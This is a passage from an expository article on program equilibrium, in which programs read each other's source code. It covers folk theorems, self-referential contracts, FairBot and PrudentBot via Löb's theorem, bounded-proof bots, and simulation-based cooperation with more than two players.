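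max over aᵢ of min over aⱼ of uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where i is the deviator and j the punisher.

Matching pennies shows how much this matters. To avoid negative payoffs, let the winner get 2 and the loser 0.

| Threat value | What the punisher does | Deviator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure minimax** | Picks a side, and the deviator replies | 2 |
| **Minimax with mixed strategies** | Tosses a coin | 1 on average |
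| **Pure maximin** | Sees the deviator's side, then replies | 0 |

The two payoffs always add up to 2, so the players cannot both get the pure minimax value of 2, and the theorem as printed would not apply to any outcome of this game. The proof covers many more outcomes, including an equilibrium in which player 1 wins nine times out of ten and player 2 averages only 0.2. In Tennenholtz's model, player 2 could refuse this and secure an average of 1 by submitting a program that tosses a coin. Fortnow's programs cannot toss coins as they run. Player 2 can choose between programs at random, but the chosen program's text already determines which side it will show. Fortnow's theorem therefore allows payoffs that earlier results excluded, but only because players cannot make their programs unpredictable.

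The theorem also requires that both players have something to gain, meaning that each could possibly get more than their threat value. Fortnow explains why with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players aim for average payoffs of 1 and 3 by playing (Up, Left) half the time and (Down, Right) the other half. Player 1 can never get more than 1, and can get it immediately by playing Up, so spending even a few steps comparing programs would leave player 1 worse off. In any equilibrium near these payoffs, player 1's program would have to move immediately, without reading the other program, and would sometimes have to play Up. But then player 2 would do better by always playing Left, so no such equilibrium exists.

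Reducing payoffs as running time increases also creates equilibria in a game that otherwise has none. Each player names an integer, and the player with the larger one gets 100. If they name the same integer, they get 50 each. There is no Nash equilibrium, because against any strategy, even a random one, the other player can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Fortnow's solution is a program that outputs 1 if the opponent has submitted the same program. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program and outputs a number one larger. Any other program submitted against it either runs forever or loses, and its player gets zero in both cases, so two copies of Fortnow's program form an equilibrium in which each player gets almost 50.

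This rules out perfect play in chess. Fortnow assumes that no fast method for perfect play exists and that a loss is worth 1 point and a win 100. Searching every possible continuation would then take so long that a player would do better to resign at once.

### Coalitions and private information

All these equilibria protect only against players who deviate alone. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz looked for strong equilibria, in which no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) explains that they used a mediator, a trusted party that plays on behalf of anyone who asks but cannot force anyone to use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects on behalf of a player who uses it alone. It is then a strong equilibrium for both players to use the mediator,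 and each receives 2 with Howard's payoffs. For symmetric games with n players, a mediator can protect the outcome with the highest total payoff against groups of up to k players whenever k! divides n. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament has 120 members, or 5!, so the result covers groups of up to five there. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) studied such mediators in theory and in laboratory experiments, and concluded that conditional commitments can increase voluntary contributions to public goods.

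People can also use commitment devices to share private information. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in one of three places, and two people must both be there to dig it up. They live at the first and second places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. Without communicating, they find it at most two thirds of the time. With commitment devices, each can choose a stubborn device, which keeps its owner at home, or a flexible one, which sends its owner to the other person's home if that person's device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible. If each chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

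Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, generalised the folk theorem to players with private information. The payoffs must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain if the others acted as though that player's information were different. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, removed this requirement by letting devices reveal verified information conditionally, and showed how to do this with programs. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also see a weak point that the other country could attack. A conditional device admits the inspectors only if the other country's device will not exploit what they find.

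### Contracts that refer to themselves

Economists arrived at similar ideas by studying contracts. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement, but this is circular if a reciprocal agreement is defined as one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal agreements. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, solve this by writing contracts in the formal language of arithmetic, so that each contract has a Gödel number and can refer to the numbers of other contracts. They start with a contract that contains a blank, x. It tells the signer to cooperate if the other contract is the text obtained by taking text number x and writing x into its blank. When they fill the blank with the number of this unfinished contract, the text it describes is the finished contract, so the signer cooperates only with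 someone who has signed the same contract. This works for any number of players and can support any combination of non-random moves that gives each player at least their pure minimax value.

These contracts can state conditions that no program can check, as long as a formula of arithmetic can express them. Even so, a contract cannot in general recognise every contract that describes a given function, however it is worded. Peters and Szentes wrote in a 2009 version that the extra conditions would let a contract cooperate with any such contract. Rice's theorem rules out this kind of recognition for programs, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski's rules it out in general for these contracts. For any statement of arithmetic, one can write a contract that defects if the statement is true and cooperates if it is false. A formula that recognised every contract that always defects would therefore pick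 out all the true statements of arithmetic, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. A contract can instead require a proof, from fixed axioms, that the two texts describe the same function. It would then recognise a copy with an extra space but still miss some equivalent contracts.

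## From identical code to proofs of cooperation, 2011–2014, and later work

Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs by a single space, as Howard had noticed. To avoid this, a program would have to respond to what its opponent does instead of how its opponent is written. In 2011, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge tried to do this by letting a program's conditions refer directly to the other player's move.

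### Conditions on the other player's move

In the simplest case of their model, each program states a condition under which it cooperates, and it defects otherwise. An outcome is coherent if both players' moves agree with the conditions in their programs. The number of coherent outcomes depends on the pair of conditions:

| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
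| Always | If player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate |
| If player 2 cooperates | If player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| If player 2 cooperates | If player 1 defects | None |
| If both cooperate | Unless both defect | All except player 1 cooperating alone |

The wording of a program's condition no longer matters. A program that cooperates "unless player 1 defects" has the same coherent outcomes as one that cooperates "if player 1 cooperates".

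A coherent outcome is a fixed point, meaning that putting the two moves into the conditions gives the same two moves back. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one if the conditions do not depend on each other in a circle, for example if they refer only to earlier rounds. In a single prisoner's dilemma, two players who each want to cooperate only with a cooperator create such a circle. Circular conditions can have several fixed points or none, which van der Hoek and colleagues do not see as a flaw, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none. But a program has to produce a move, and Barasz and colleagues object that such conditions do not tell it which one.

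### Löb's theorem

FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects, so its definition always determines a move.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs have Gödel numbers, so a statement of arithmetic can express "this program cooperates with that one" or "PA proves A". Logicians write the latter as □A. In 1955 Martin Löb published a theorem about such statements:

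If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □A → A, the statement that A is true if PA proves it, then PA also proves A. PA therefore proves □A → A only for statements A that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because everything PA proves is true, so □A → A is true for every A.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Let L be the sentence "if PA proves L, then A".

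1. If PA proves L, it also proves that L has a proof, and L then gives A. This reasoning can itself be carried out in PA, so PA proves □L → □A.
2. PA proves □A → A by assumption, so it also proves □L → A.
3. But □L → A is exactly what L states, so PA proves L.
4. PA can confirm that this proof exists, so it proves □L. Together with step 2, this gives A.

If A is a contradiction, □A → A means that PA is consistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

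### Two FairBots

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, although FairBot's definition also seems compatible with mutual defection. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so PA proves □B → A. In the same way, PA proves □A → B.
2. Together, these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
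3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection. CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is FairBot with the moves exchanged, so the same argument shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

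FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so it can't be exploited as long as everything PA proves is true. A player who replaces FairBot with another program therefore can't get 3 against it. Two FairBots get 2 each by cooperating, so neither player can gain by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

The argument does not depend on how the programs are written. A FairBot in C++ cooperates with one in Python, and the two can even use different axioms if these have a suitable common core. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because FairBot doesn't have to recognise every program that would cooperate with it. It defects if it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate.

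Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues date his unpublished draft to 2012 in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. He also posted parts of a draft on the internet forum LessWrong, in which his program looks for a proof that both players will make the same move. In April 2013, a group at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley, California, developed the idea into a more general theory. Barasz and colleagues published it in January 2014, and LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a shorter workshop version the same year.

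### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can be those of a prisoner's dilemma in which the person cooperates by going out and the virus, like CooperateBot, cooperates by not mutating. But the lack of a mutation is no reason to infect friends.

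Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two checks:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the check against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. With Howard's payoffs, the results are:

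| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The added axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but ruling out a proof that it cooperates requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, neither FairBot nor another PrudentBot would pass the check for defection against DefectBot. With PA+1, both pass. PA can confirm that PA+1 contains the required proof, and the rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots.

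PrudentBot also needs to check how its opponent plays against a third program. Suppose a program had no such check, and its move depended only on what PA proves about how the opponent plays against it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so the program must play the same move against both and cooperate with CooperateBot too.

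### Why no program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, but no program can do best against all possible opponents. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X then gets at most 1 from it, while any other program can get at least 2.

This opponent recognises X by its text. Barasz and colleagues therefore also looked for a best program among what they call modal agents, which respond only to what is provable about their opponent's behaviour. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not. Barasz and colleagues found similar obstacles among modal agents. For example, the modal agent TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1.

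Other modal agents resemble FairBot but search for proofs in stronger and stronger systems. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the later agents in this series. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, and think PrudentBot does well enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet. They could not turn this judgment into a formal definition of the best program, but they did not rule one out.

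A program can also become exploitable if it bases its move on how its opponent treats a third program. JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. An opponent that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else gets a payoff of 3 against JustBot.

In other games, two programs like FairBot may have several outcomes they could agree on. Barasz and colleagues note that their method does not solve the resulting bargaining problem.

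### Proofs of limited length

No ordinary program can implement FairBot as defined above, because no program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. A search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. A practical version checks only proofs of up to k symbols. Later papers call this version DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, because both of their proof searches then succeed. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved for proofs of limited length. The bots do not need an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs, which would not fit into k symbols. The argument works because the lengths of the proofs it uses grow far more slowly than k.

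Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named the subject open-source game theory. They also had human institutions in mind, since one company can read another's bylaws. They showed that some designs cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect, and they listed ten open problems.

Duclaux and colleagues found that one of the examples from 2022 was wrong. Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID, a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", cooperates with CooperateBot. But a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement DIMCID searches for, and DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects therefore exists when k is large enough, so DIMCID defects against every opponent.

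Duclaux and colleagues also settled one of the open problems, which asked what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot with the same k. Their solution uses the symmetry between the two programs:

1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse.
2. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues constructed, the same exchange turns every proof into another proof of equal length. Each program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the exchanged search does.
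3. If the exchange is made in both programs, both moves are reversed. But the result is the same pair of programs with the players swapped, so the two programs must have made opposite moves to begin with.
4. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates. It defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With Howard's payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, whatever the value of k. Duclaux and colleagues verified this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their result applies to their own proof system, which they designed to treat the two moves symmetrically.

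PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way because its check against DefectBot requires a proof that another program's search fails, and that proof may be longer than the search limit. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be false, so the search fails and the program defects. No proof of up to k symbols can show that the search fails, because it would also prove that the program defects, and the search would have found it. If PrudentBot uses the same limit for both checks, Duclaux and colleagues can show only that two copies both cooperate or both defect. Which happens depends on an unsolved question about how long a proof of consistency has to be. Barasz and colleagues had expected their results to carry over to proofs of limited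 length with the right parameters, which could include a higher limit for the check against DefectBot.

### Partial knowledge of the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that cannot read each other's code in full. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of those it proved would cooperate.

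Partial information about the opponent's program is provably useless if both players can always change their own move without changing what the other program receives. Equilibria in which neither player randomises then lead only to the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, if a program knows only how its opponent behaves on certain test inputs, a player could submit a program that cooperates on the tests and defects in the actual game. Cooperation is possible only if the information reveals something about what the opponent will do in the game itself.

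### Simulation with a chance of stopping

A program can simulate its opponent instead of searching for proofs about it, but two simulators may run each other forever, as Fortnow's could. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

If two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends when a program cooperates immediately. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. Each chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1.

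Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent expects

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is less than 1/2, this rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. At exactly 1/2, q makes no difference, so full cooperation is still a best reply. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for ε because it uses different payoffs.

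The program is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.1, it averages 0.9 against DefectBot, which averages 1.2. But it is easy to write and only needs to run its opponent. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about an opponent's output may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network.

Oesterheld also showed that his simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, whether it moves immediately or copies FairBot. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. These two facts satisfy the condition for Löb's theorem, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the simulating program, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. It has to accept opponents whose probability of defecting against DefectBot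 meets a threshold, which can be at most 1 − ε.

### More than two players

With three players, Oesterheld's program may never finish if it simulates both opponents, because each simulation can start two more. With ε = 0.1, the programs would produce a move only about 11% of the time. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem, but it fails in the three-player game from Tennenholtz's section, where player 1 must take points from whoever defected. If player 2 defects in the simulation, player 1's program cannot determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

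Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program use a sequence of random numbers to draw a number of rounds, T. If T is zero, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players in T earlier rounds, giving each simulated program the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Every simulated program therefore has a smaller T, so the simulations eventually end. The program can also determine who defected first, as in a repeated game.

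If all the programs receive the same random sequence, their equilibria can produce any payoffs that are feasible with correlated play and give each player more than their minimax value. This result covers correlated play, which Tennenholtz's folk theorem excludes, but leaves out payoffs exactly at the minimax value.

The method still works in the three-player game when each program has its own random sequence. Suppose player 2 defects with probability q. Player 2 gains 5q points, but each of the others detects the defection with probability at least q(1 − ε), and player 2 loses three points for each punishment. The net gain is therefore at most 5q − 6q(1 − ε), which is negative if ε is below 1/6.

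It does not work in every game. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, and the others each detect this independently with probability 3/4 and respond by hiring a lawyer. They both hire one only 9/16 of the time, so pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

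Tennenholtz's programs could sustain payoffs of 10 each, because they compare texts and always detect a deviation. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot do this without shared randomness, provided that they cannot punish a deviator by running forever. Exactly which payoffs such programs can sustain remains open.
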